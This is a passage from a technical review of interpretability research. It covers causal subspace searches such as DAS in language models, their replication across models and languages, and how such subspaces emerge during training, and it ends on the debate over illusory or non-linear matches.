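Gemma answers digit-labelled questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, so an inability to do the task does not explain the last result. The subspace seems to encode the position independently of the source's labels, while the model relies on more than this subspace when it answers with a digit. The same asymmetry appeared with DAS, PSI and a variant of PSI trained only on the model's top answer.

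### Found in one model but not in another

Few clear cases exist of a variable that one capable model has and another lacks. Some apparent cases are really gaps in testing.

The position of a repeated name is one of these. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Mueller and colleagues hypothesize two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. They searched for them only in GPT-2 small, in the outputs of four attention heads that earlier work had identified. Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B also complete such sentences correctly in 99, 83 and 71 per cent of cases, but the benchmark reports no subspace search on this task in any of them.

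In GPT-2 small, the evidence is good for the position and weak for the identity. The main score is the squared error between the model's preference for one name over the other and the preference the hypothesis predicts, so lower is better.

| Intervention | Position: error | Position: IIA | Identity: error | Identity: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.19 | 33.3% | 5.39 | 100.0% |
| Random subspace | 5.87 | 40.5% | 3.69 | 99.4% |
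| Whole output of the heads | 2.45 | 77.2% | 2.82 | 95.7% |
| DAS, as published | 2.20 | | 2.08 | |
| DAS, rerun by Muratore and Mathis | 2.27 | 79.0% | 2.93 | 98.8% |

Moving the identity should not change which name the model writes, so IIA does not distinguish a good subspace from no intervention. That leaves the error as the only measure, and Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce the published figure. Their rerun did slightly worse than swapping the heads' whole output.

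DAS scored much higher for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-2B, but this may not mean that only Llama has the variable. In the half of the test pairs where the answer should always change, the carry is perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer. Mueller and colleagues describe the Llama result on the random pairs alone as a total failure, and they suspect that the search found the tens digit.

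Gemma's result also depends on the scoring method. PSI reached 46 per cent at layer 20 when the model had to write the predicted sum in full, and 69 per cent when Muratore and Mathis tested only whether the model preferred the predicted sum to the same sum with the other carry. The swap changes something related to the carry, but the digits the model then writes often match neither sum. (The arithmetic scores differ between published versions of the benchmark, and those quoted here are from the latest.) On this evidence, neither model has a clean carry variable.

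DAS separates city facts about equally well in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. PSI's accuracy on these facts is close to that of the random subspace at almost every layer, which suggests that the separation is weak in both families.

The circular arrangement of numbers is the best candidate for a real difference between models, since steering along it controlled sums in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Gemma4-12B.

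### Fifteen languages in four models

A multilingual model allows a strict test of transfer because all its languages share the same layers and coordinates. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) learned directions in one language and applied them to others. It used two models designed to be multilingual, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion), and two that handle many languages without being designed for it, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B.

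The researchers used three constructions, shown here in Italian:

- **Subject–verb agreement:** "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" (the man near the table) → "è" (is), and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" (the men near the table) → "sono" (are).
- **Pronoun for a name:** "Mario rise perché" (Mario laughed because) → "lui" (he), and "Maria rise perché" → "lei" (she).
- **Gap:** "So che lei vide" (I know that she saw) → "il" (the), and "So cosa lei vide" (I know what she saw) → a full stop.

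A language did not need to have all three constructions to be included. Chinese, for example, does not mark number in this way. The tests covered agreement in twelve languages, pronouns in thirteen and gaps in seven. The seven languages tested for gaps were also tested for the other two constructions: English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction, and fell below 80 per cent only for Llama-3.2 1B on Bulgarian agreement.

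The search for single directions followed the method of Arora and colleagues, but used only training examples that the model got right. Researchers could then use the direction learned at "man" in English to replace the corresponding part of the state at "uomo" in Italian. If the two languages share a number variable, the model's answer should move from "è" ("is") towards "sono" ("are").

There were three controls:

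- **Random labels:** the same sentences, with the answers replaced by unrelated words such as "dog" and "give".
- **Other constructions:** a direction learned on agreement, applied to pronouns or gaps.
- **New grammatical labels:** different answers that obey the same rule, such as "has" and "have" in place of "is" and "are". A good direction should work on these. The pronoun task has no such alternatives.

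Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than transfer to random labels or other constructions in every model, construction and position. In all four models, the effective position also shifted from the early words to the last one across successive layers, so the rough order of processing was the same.

Arora and colleagues' control task ran a new search on arbitrary answers. The random-label control instead took a direction trained on "is" and "are" and checked whether it also affected "dog" and "give", which tests how specific the direction is but not how powerful the search is. The cross-lingual test partly makes up for this, because a direction that DAS had fitted to incidental features of the English sentences would probably not work in Bulgarian.

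With new grammatical labels, agreement still transferred significantly better than both controls. Gap directions transferred better than directions from other constructions, but their advantage over random labels was significant only at the verb in both Llama models and Tiny Aya, and at the noun phrase in Llama-3.2 1B. The researchers attribute the mostly nonsignificant results to the small number of languages and to dividing the transfer scores by the very high scores within each language. Those explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for a shared gap variable is weaker than the evidence for a shared number variable.

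### Closer languages share more

Transfer varied between languages. The researchers used a database of syntactic features to measure *typological distance*, how much two languages differ in their grammar. They predicted the best log odds-ratio at each position from this distance, model size, and their interaction. The table shows how much the log odds-ratio changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

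| Construction | Position of the swap | Typological distance | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Subject | −0.58 | 0.36 |
| | "near" | −0.56 | 0.27 |
| | Second noun | −0.43 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun for a name | Name | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| | Verb | −0.32 | 0.38 |
| | "because" | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gap | "that" or "what" | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| | "she" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| | Verb | −1.04 | 0.22 |

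All the effects of distance are significant, and none of the effects of size are. An effect of −0.58 means that the factor by which a swap multiplies the odds is 56 per cent as large in a language one standard deviation further away.

The researchers had expected smaller models to share more between languages, since they have less room for separate mechanisms. The table does not support that, but it is only weak evidence that size does not matter. The regression covers only four models, all with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, and they also differ in training data and design. Distance mattered slightly more in larger models at three of the nine positions.

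Language family predicted transfer less well than distance did. Swaps within a family had significantly stronger effects than swaps across all languages at only some positions for agreement and pronouns, and at none for gaps. When the researchers plotted the languages by their patterns of transfer, the Romance, Slavic and Germanic languages each tended to form a loose cluster.

Because the sentences in different languages are close translations, the directions might only link translated words, such as "man" and "uomo", and so seem to carry grammar. Transfer also beat the controls between languages written in different scripts, which is evidence against this. The researchers' two arguments are weaker. The first is the success with new labels, but those change only the answers and leave "man" and "uomo" in place. The second is that transfer weakens with distance between languages, which they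 would not expect from a list of translations. However, their measurements show that languages with similar grammar also share more tokens and more cognates (related words such as "night" and German "Nacht"), so word matching could weaken with distance too.

The amount of training text in each language explained less than one might expect about how well directions transferred between languages. In mGPT, whose training data are public, the researchers correlated the number of documents in each language with how well directions transferred from and to it.

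| Correlation in mGPT | Agreement | Pronouns | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and outward transfer | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Documents and inward transfer | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Outward and inward transfer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Closeness to the other languages and overall transfer | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Boguraev and colleagues had found that directions tend to transfer from frequent English gap constructions to rare ones. Across languages, however, those whose directions worked well in other languages were also those where other languages' directions worked well. Most of these languages, which the researchers call *hubs*, have grammar close to that of many others in the sample. The researchers conclude that the quantity of training text matters little, though the correlations for pronouns are too high to dismiss. All the figures are rough because there are only seven to thirteen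 languages per construction.

### Which findings replicate

In the table, "yes" means that swaps had a clear effect in every model searched, though the subspaces may have differed in dimension or depth.

| Variable | Models searched | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject number | BERT, nine Pythia models, GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, mGPT, Tiny Aya | Yes, and across twelve languages within one model |
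| Gender suggested by a name | Nine Pythia models, Llama-3.2, mGPT, Tiny Aya | Yes, except in Pythia-14M, which is close to guessing |
| A gap left by "who" or "what" | Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen2, Llama-3.2, mGPT, Tiny Aya | Yes, but transfer to new words is doubtful |
| Context for "any" or "ever" | Nine Pythia models | Within one family, and doubtful in Pythia-14M |
| Sentiment | GPT-2 and Pythia | Yes, in these two older families |
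| Metaphorical or literal use | Seven Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Mixtral models | Yes, with IIA between 0.64 and 0.84 |
| Acceptance of an invented drug name | OLMo-3-7B | One model only |
| Order of items in a list | Llama, Qwen1.5, Pythia, Float-7B | Yes |
| Position of the correct option | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes |
| Position of a repeated name | GPT-2 small | One model only |
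| Pronoun a text has given someone | Six Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen models | Unclear, because the search had no control task |
| A city's country | Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 | Partly, because other facts often change too |
| Result of a sum | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma4-12B, Ministral-3-14B | Yes, but much weaker in Ministral |
| Carry | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Olmo-3-7B | No clean variable in any of them |
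| Size of a number in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | One model only |
| Differences between numbers and between units | Six Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models | Yes, in most layers |

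## When the subspaces appear during training

The searches described so far mostly used models that had finished training. Some developers also release checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can repeat a search on each one and see when a subspace appears. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step is one update of the weights, based on about two million tokens of text.

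### Two dependencies in Pythia-1B

Arora and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer DAS search on early checkpoints of Pythia-1B for two tasks:

- No / The athlete that loved the ministers has landed → any / some
- My friend reported who / that the uncle forged the painting with the help of → . / him

The table lists the positions where a swap began to change the answer. The token counts are approximate.

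| Step | Tokens seen | "Any" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 billion | "No", in all layers but the last, and "landed" | |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | "has" joins in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" shrinks to the early layers | "who", "the" and the last word |
| 3,000 | 6 billion | "that" joins | |
| After 10,000 | 21 billion | | "forged" joins |

In both tasks, the model first moves information directly from the word that differs to the last word, and later adds intermediate positions. Arora and colleagues conclude that it learns both mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually.

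The evidence that the stages occur in this order is stronger than the evidence that they occur suddenly. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a position that became important gradually over several hundred steps would seem to do so suddenly. All the changes for "any" in the table fall within the first 2 per cent of training, where denser checkpoints would help most.

### An effect before any training

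DAS found an effect at every checkpoint, including the one before training. An untrained model has not learned that "any" needs a negation, but its random layers still carry some trace of whether the sentence began with "No" or "The". DAS can find a direction along which that trace happens to make "any" more likely. Using more flexible, non-linear maps, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) got near-perfect scores even from untrained Pythia models in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The next section discusses this problem.

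A DAS score at one checkpoint therefore does not show that the model has learned anything. Comparing it with results from the control task with arbitrary answers, results for directions from methods that do not train on the output, and the model's accuracy on the task could help. The checkpoint plots show raw log odds-ratios, but the results for the two smallest Pythia models illustrate each comparison. The 14M model has barely learned "any" and the 31M model has learned it, so they can stand in for a model before and after learning, though they differ in size rather than training time.

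| Measure for "any" | Pythia-14M | Pythia-31M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 84% |
| DAS | 5.62 | 5.16 |
| DAS selectivity | 2.15 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.64 | 2.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.67 | 2.01 |
| Whole state | 0.68 | 2.09 |

Both DAS measures are higher in the model that can hardly do the task, so the control task would be misleading here. It works better for the gap task in the list above, where selectivity rises from 0.44 in the 14M model to 1.83 in the 31M model as accuracy rises from 49 to 67 per cent.

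The last three measures roughly triple for "any". None of them is trained on the output, so their swaps should favour "any" only if the model itself links it to the negation. Accuracy measures whether the model has learned the task, but not where in the state the variable sits. The most convincing sign of learning would be accuracy and the effect of the probe direction rising together.

Another useful baseline is the score of the same search on the same architecture at step 0, before the model has learned anything. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a finished model, reporting its DAS results only as a margin over a random subspace and a second baseline. A random subspace is a weaker check on the search than the step-0 score, because it has not been trained to produce the answer.

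The order in which positions join is fairly trustworthy because probes largely agreed with DAS about which positions are important, but the strength of the DAS effect at the earliest checkpoints is not.

### Learning from a child's amount of text

Pythia was trained on billions of tokens before its gap mechanism appeared, far more than any child hears. *Filling in the Mechanisms* repeated the search on 19 checkpoints of the GPT-2-sized model from the section on gaps. That model was trained on the BabyLM corpus, which includes transcribed speech to children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained a one-dimensional DAS direction at six positions in each of the 12 layers. The table shows the log odds-ratio at the best layer for questions such as "What did the student read".

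| Tokens seen | Log odds-ratio | Comparable child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0.8 | |
| 10 million | about 3 | 2 to 5 years old |
| 50 million | about 8 | |
| 100 million | 10.6 | about 12 years old |

Transfer between questions and topicalization ("Actually, the book the author read") grew over the same period. The results show no point at which two separate mechanisms merged into one. Averaged over all 19 checkpoints, a direction scored 1.33 higher on the construction it came from than on the other. The researchers also followed the model through ten passes over the corpus, or a billion tokens. The effects began to level off at 500 to 700 million tokens, and transfer between the constructions changed little after 100 million. It is unclear whether topicalization remained the better construction to transfer from, because the difference faded according to the study's text but persisted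 according to one plot's caption.

Infants show some sensitivity to these dependencies at about 18 months, and children have robust knowledge of them between the ages of three and five. The researchers conclude that the model needs far more text than a child, and that children probably rely on biases specific to language as well as general statistical learning.

This conclusion depends on what counts as having learned the dependency. Based on the Pythia results, the researchers treat scores of 3 to 6 as moderate and above 8 as strong. But Pythia-14M scored 5.62 on "any" without having learned it, so a score of 3 could come from the search itself. The study reports no control task, though the low score at 1 million tokens partly substitutes for one, since the same search found little there. A model can have the variable without scoring 8, though, because the log odds-ratio also grows with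 the model's confidence. Infant studies use a weaker standard, testing for any sensitivity at all. The researchers also tuned the search on the 100-million-token checkpoint, so its settings may suit earlier checkpoints less well.

Comparing the two models shows that token count is a poor measure of how much training a dependency needs. The gap effect appeared in Pythia-1B after about 4 billion tokens, forty times as many as the BabyLM model had been trained on when it scored 10.6. But by 100 million tokens, Pythia's weights had been updated only about 50 times, which may explain much of why the effect appeared later. Pythia was also tested on harder sentences, with the gap at the end of a long prepositional phrase.

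### A state whose effect reverses

A position can matter at two checkpoints but do different things at each. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences with a repeated name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, Pythia models prefer "John" to the right answer, "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M favoured the right name in only 32 per cent of prompts, although it was still getting better at predicting text overall. All nine other versions of this model, trained with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fell below 50 per cent early in training.

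Across a few layers, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the whole state at the second "John" with the state at "Alice" from a sentence in which Alice gives the drink. The table shows the resulting change in the model's log odds of "Mary" against "John".

| Model | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.84 | −4.12 |
| Pythia-12B | +0.43 | −3.96 |
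| OLMo-1B | +0.04 | −5.14 |

Early in training, the models do better without the original state at that position, but by the end they depend on it. In OLMo-1B, the early change raises the odds of "Mary" by less than 5 per cent, while the final one divides them by about 170. The early effect is reliably above zero (95 per cent interval 0.035 to 0.055), but the OLMo-1B result mostly shows a state going from almost irrelevant to essential. The Pythia results show a change in function more clearly.

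In Pythia-160M, at both checkpoints, replacing the state with a random vector of the same length had almost the same effect as replacing it with the state from "Alice". The change therefore comes from removing the original state, not from adding "Alice".

Dahiya and Blondin trace the reversal in the smaller Pythia models to two computations that develop at different times. At step 2,000, some attention heads already copy the repeated name to the output. Another head later lowers the repeated name's score. It gives the second "John" less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000, 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent at the end of training. Putting this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model changed the preference from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its final value of 3.79.

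These experiments replace whole states, so they do not show that any one subspace changed its function. One part of the state could have caused the early harm and another part the later benefit. The results still suggest that a subspace search could miss a variable that is present at an early checkpoint. At step 2,000, swapping the right variable could push the model away from the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts, and the search would count the swap as a failure.

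In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of the state are enough to preserve a model's predictions at each checkpoint. They studied eight checkpoints and six layers in each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B. They split each state into components using four standard methods, learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each component, and ran the rest of the model on the weighted sum.

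A median of 6.6 per cent of the available components was enough to keep the predictions almost unchanged, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points. These components reproduced the state very badly, with an error equal to 96 per cent of its variance. Most of the variation in a state therefore seems to matter little to the next word, at least for the single prediction per text that was tested.

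In the Pythia models, the chosen components preserved the predictions less well at later checkpoints, but in EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter multilingual model, they preserved them better. When Bernas and colleagues chose components to reproduce the state, the layers where the replacement most disturbed predictions shifted deeper into the network over training in six of the seven models. This is consistent with layers changing roles, but Bernas and colleagues warn that they did not track individual components or determine when any concept appeared.

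*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares individual features, using one sparse dictionary for several checkpoints and measuring how much each feature affects the output at each of them. Among the 100 most influential features at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, many mattered at both later checkpoints, where the model performed equally well, but many others mattered almost exclusively at one. The internal causes of a behaviour can therefore keep changing after the behaviour itself has stopped changing.

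### Does one direction last through training?

All the DAS studies above ran a new search at each checkpoint. Testing whether a variable stays in the same place would require applying a direction found at one checkpoint to another, or at least measuring the angle between the two checkpoints' directions. A short literature search found no DAS study that does either. Dalton's search for the carry at two post-training stages of Olmo also learned a separate subspace at each stage.

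The closest evidence comes from probes. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for nine tasks on checkpoints of five BERT models, each trained from different random starting weights, over two million training steps. Knowledge of syntax grew rapidly up to about step 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of training. They also measured the angles between the probes' subspaces, where 0 degrees means identical and 90 means unrelated. Subspaces from two runs with the same starting weights but slightly different data were about 60 degrees apart, which is within the range between checkpoints of a single run. Subspaces from runs with different starting weights were more than 80 degrees apart, even at the same step.

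Suppose the later checkpoint holds the variable along a single direction, and we swap along an older direction at an angle θ to it. Under the linear approximation from the section on agreement, the swap moves the state by cos θ times the full amount, and each unit of movement has cos θ times the full effect. The total effect is therefore cos²θ of the full one, or a quarter at 60 degrees. This means a swap along an old direction could work badly even if the model had kept the variable throughout.

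Some directions turn less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a probe direction across stages of Olmo's training. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the post-trained versions was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. By the same formula, a swap along the base model's direction would keep 52 per cent of its effect in the smaller model and 69 per cent in the larger. The post-trained versions' directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998.

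Directions may keep changing after a model has learned a rule. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly Pythia models prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". This preference levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, but the word vectors didn't reach their final directions until after 100 billion. If the directions for grammatical number drift with the word vectors, a direction found at step 3,000 might fail at the final checkpoint even though the model's grammar had hardly changed.

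The angle between directions found at two checkpoints doesn't show whether the model has moved the variable. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) points out that a rotated representation can still implement the same algorithm, and a stable direction may have no effect on the output. Probe directions also vary with the probe's training data, so the angles overstate how much the model itself changed. A direct test would swap activations along the old direction at the later checkpoint and compare the effect with swapping along a newly learned direction, with a control task for both. If the old direction failed and the new one worked, the model would have moved the variable. If the old direction pushed the answer the wrong way, the later layers would have changed how they use that direction.

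## What the size of a subspace shows about encoding

The searches described so far swapped anything from one dimension to about half of a model's state. In most of them, the experimenter chose the size of the subspace, so it doesn't measure how much room the variable takes up.

| Variable | Values in the test | Dimensions swapped | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number, gender of a name, presence of a gap | 2 each | 1 each | Fixed in advance |
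| Size of a number in the prompt | Two-digit numbers | 1 | Fixed in advance |
| Literal or metaphorical use | 2 | 16 or 32 | Better of two sizes |
| Position of the correct option | 4 | 16 | Fixed in advance |
| Answer to a sum | 100 | 22 | Smallest of three sizes to pass a threshold |
| Whether a price is above a lower limit | 2 | about 200 to 400 | Learned by Boundless DAS |
| Facts about an entity | Up to 158 | Mostly 512 or 2,048 | Best of four sizes |
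| Differences between numbers and between units | Many | 1,024 for the two together | Fixed in advance, with similar results at three other sizes |
| Carry (not found) | 2 | about 2,100 | Learned by Boundless DAS |

Six of these variables have only two values, yet their subspaces range from 1 dimension to about 2,100. The size seems to depend more on the search method than on the variable. Even a learned size means little if the search failed. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues found that the learned boundary shrank to zero at places where the state had no causal role, while Dalton's failed searches for the carry ended with subspaces about half the size of the state.

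### How many dimensions to expect

The average states for the n values of a variable span at most n − 1 dimensions. They span exactly n − 1 if they are in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others. Ten unordered values would then take nine dimensions, as the digit readout in Gemma4 does, and 158 countries would take 157.

Values with some structure can take fewer dimensions. An ordered quantity may need only one, because its values can lie in order along a line. A cycle needs two. On the ten-hour clock from the section on arithmetic, 1 is at 36 degrees and 9 is at 324. Both angles have a cosine of 0.81, so a swap that carried only the cosine would leave 1 and 9 indistinguishable. A helix, which circles while moving along a line, takes three dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies that found days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

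A two-digit answer has 100 possible values, which could span up to 99 dimensions. If a model represented the tens digit and the units digit separately, with each digit's ten values in general position, 9 + 9 = 18 dimensions would be enough. Juan and colleagues chose 22 dimensions for Gemma4, which is close to 18, but they chose from only three sizes, so the match is weak evidence for separate digits.

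A variable with many values does not necessarily need many dimensions either. A model could place the ten digits at ten points on a circle, and an output layer with one vector pointing toward each point could pick the right digit from those two dimensions.

### One direction for two values

By the rough formula from the section on agreement, swapping along a direction a of length one has the effect (a·d)(a·g), where d is the difference between the source and base states and g is the gradient of the answer. The best direction lies halfway between d and g, and its effect is

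best effect = (|d||g| + d·g) / 2

where |d| and |g| are the lengths of the two vectors. Swapping the whole state has the effect d·g, which is never larger. Adding more dimensions to the best direction cannot help, because every direction perpendicular to it moves the answer the wrong way or not at all. So for any single pair of inputs, under this approximation, the best subspace has one dimension, however the model encodes the variable.

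When a variable has only two values, all the pairs are much alike. The difference d and the gradient g mostly just change sign when the base and source are swapped, so one direction can work for every pair. We would therefore expect a one-dimensional subspace to succeed under many different encodings. The experimenter also chose both the two values and the rank, so the subspace's success is weak evidence of how many dimensions the model uses.

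The same goes for a variable with many values if the test includes only two of them. A search trained only on swaps between Paris and Tokyo might find a single direction that changes the country, but that would not mean "country" is one-dimensional. The evidence that a variable is one-dimensional is stronger for the size of numbers in Qwen2.5, where one direction had to work for many numbers and comparisons.

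If swapping k dimensions works, the intervention needs at most k, but the rest of the state may also encode the variable. A model could store "the subject is plural" twice, in one direction for choosing a verb and another for choosing between "himself" and "themselves". A search trained on "is" and "are" would find the first copy and miss the second. A real example is in Schiffman's agreement tests, where the unembedding direction was sufficient for agreement but not necessary. To show that a subspace holds all of a variable, an experimenter has to remove the subspace, or swap everything outside it, and check what the model can still do.

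The size of a subspace also affects how much the search can fit. A search for a k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional state has k(n − k) free numbers to set. In a state of 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,095 for a single direction and about 1.8 million for 512 dimensions. A large subspace that works is therefore weaker evidence than a small one, unless it also works on quite different inputs. In the sentiment test, for example, extra dimensions made results worse on new text. By the same reasoning, the failure to find a carry is more informative because the search had over four million free numbers.

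### Success in a model that has learned nothing

The Alpaca study also shows what a search can fit by chance. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if an amount of money lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise. It answers 85 per cent of these questions correctly. One of the two best-supported hypotheses uses a single variable for whether the amount is above the lower limit, and it reached an IIA of 0.90. The other adds a second variable for whether the amount is below the upper limit, and it reached 0.86.

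Wu and colleagues then ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of an untrained LLaMA-7B, which has Alpaca's architecture but random weights. This model got almost none of the questions right. The IIA ranged from 0 to 69 per cent depending on the token, while always predicting the more common answer would score 66 per cent. Where the IIA was near 66 per cent, the search had found directions that made "yes" or "no" likely but did not distinguish between them. The search could also find directions that made the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" likely.

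This limited success did not transfer to new conditions. When Wu and colleagues changed the inputs or instructions, or applied the subspace to another untrained model with different random weights, the IIA fell to zero. In Alpaca, a subspace trained with one pair of price limits scored 0.95 with another pair. Subspaces still scored 0.83 after the researchers added irrelevant text or changed the answers to "True" and "False". The transfer tests separated the trained model from the untrained one much more clearly than the original scores did.

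### A direction that is normally dormant

A search can also mislead in a trained model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output, with three hidden neurons:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

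The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries the input to the output.

| What we swap | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

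The last direction mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The coordinate along it is 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source, and swapping in the source's value adds the difference of 2.83, which changes the base state by (2, 2, 0). The disconnected neuron differs between the two inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the dormant neuron, which affects the output. The result looks exactly like a successful swap of the input, although neither neuron normally passes the input on.

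The formula for the best direction shows why a search would find such mixtures. If d and g are perpendicular, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping only along the direction halfway between them has an effect of |d||g|/2. That direction gives equal weight to a part that varies and a part that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that this mixture is optimal for an illusion.

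They looked for a real case in GPT-2 small, using sentences that repeat one of two names and that the model should continue with the other. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched mainly in the hidden neurons of the feed-forward block in layer 8. The block has 3,072 hidden neurons but its output to the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. Earlier work on the same task had found no significant role for this block.

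The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, that each swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
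| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping every neuron in the block had no useful effect, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction disconnected from the block's output was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues also derived a residual-stream direction from the attention heads that read the variable, without training it on the output, and it flipped 45.1 per cent of answers.

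They conclude that searches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem. This is reassuring, since most of the searches in earlier sections took place there, but a one-dimensional swap that does far better than swapping the whole state is still suspicious. The number comparison in Qwen2.5 had this pattern, and so did the average over the grammatical tasks in Pythia-6.9B, though agreement alone did not.

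### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the states a model produces need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction will often have a disconnected part too.

They apply the test to the third neuron of the toy network, which both teams regard as genuine. The neuron's connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that part unchanged in the swap formula moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the neuron.

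This example depends on how the connected part is scaled. It is shorter than length one, and Makelov and colleagues scale it to length one before the swap. According to a footnote in the reply, scaling would make the mismatch worse, but the calculation shows the opposite. The state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the output is a single number and every direction with any effect has the same connected part, up to length. The toy network is too small for the test to distinguish the third neuron from the misleading direction, but the general point about genuine directions still holds.

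The reply also questions the GPT-2 evidence. The model gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, so Wu and colleagues interpret flipping only 4 per cent of the answers as a failed search. The other measure, the share of the model's preference for the right name that is removed, can be large when little has changed. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without flipping the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it never flips the answer alone. Both arguments are sound, and the feed-forward direction has a real but partial effect.

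The second experiment in the original paper is easier to fault, because Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As the reply points out, such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

The two teams agree on the residual stream. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70 per cent there, compared with 4 per cent in the feed-forward block. They also note that a two-valued variable may not always fit into one dimension, so a weak one-dimensional result does not rule out a variable.

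The remaining dispute is partly about what a swap should establish. A dormant route works as well as any other for controlling the answer, but it is a false positive for a claim about encoding, because the model does not use that route on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block with the residual stream.

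### Maps that are not linear

All these arguments concern linear subspaces, which DAS finds by rotating the state, but nothing in the idea of matching an algorithm to a network requires a rotation. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if any invertible map may take its place. They prove that some such map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

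- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to give each variable one of its own and leave at least one over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a different state, so the map can identify the input from its state, compute the variable's value and write it into one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return a state that leads to the predicted output, so the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the model.

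The proof assigns every variable a single coordinate, whether the variable has two values or 158. So unless we restrict the map, the dimension of a variable's subspace shows nothing about how the model encodes the variable.

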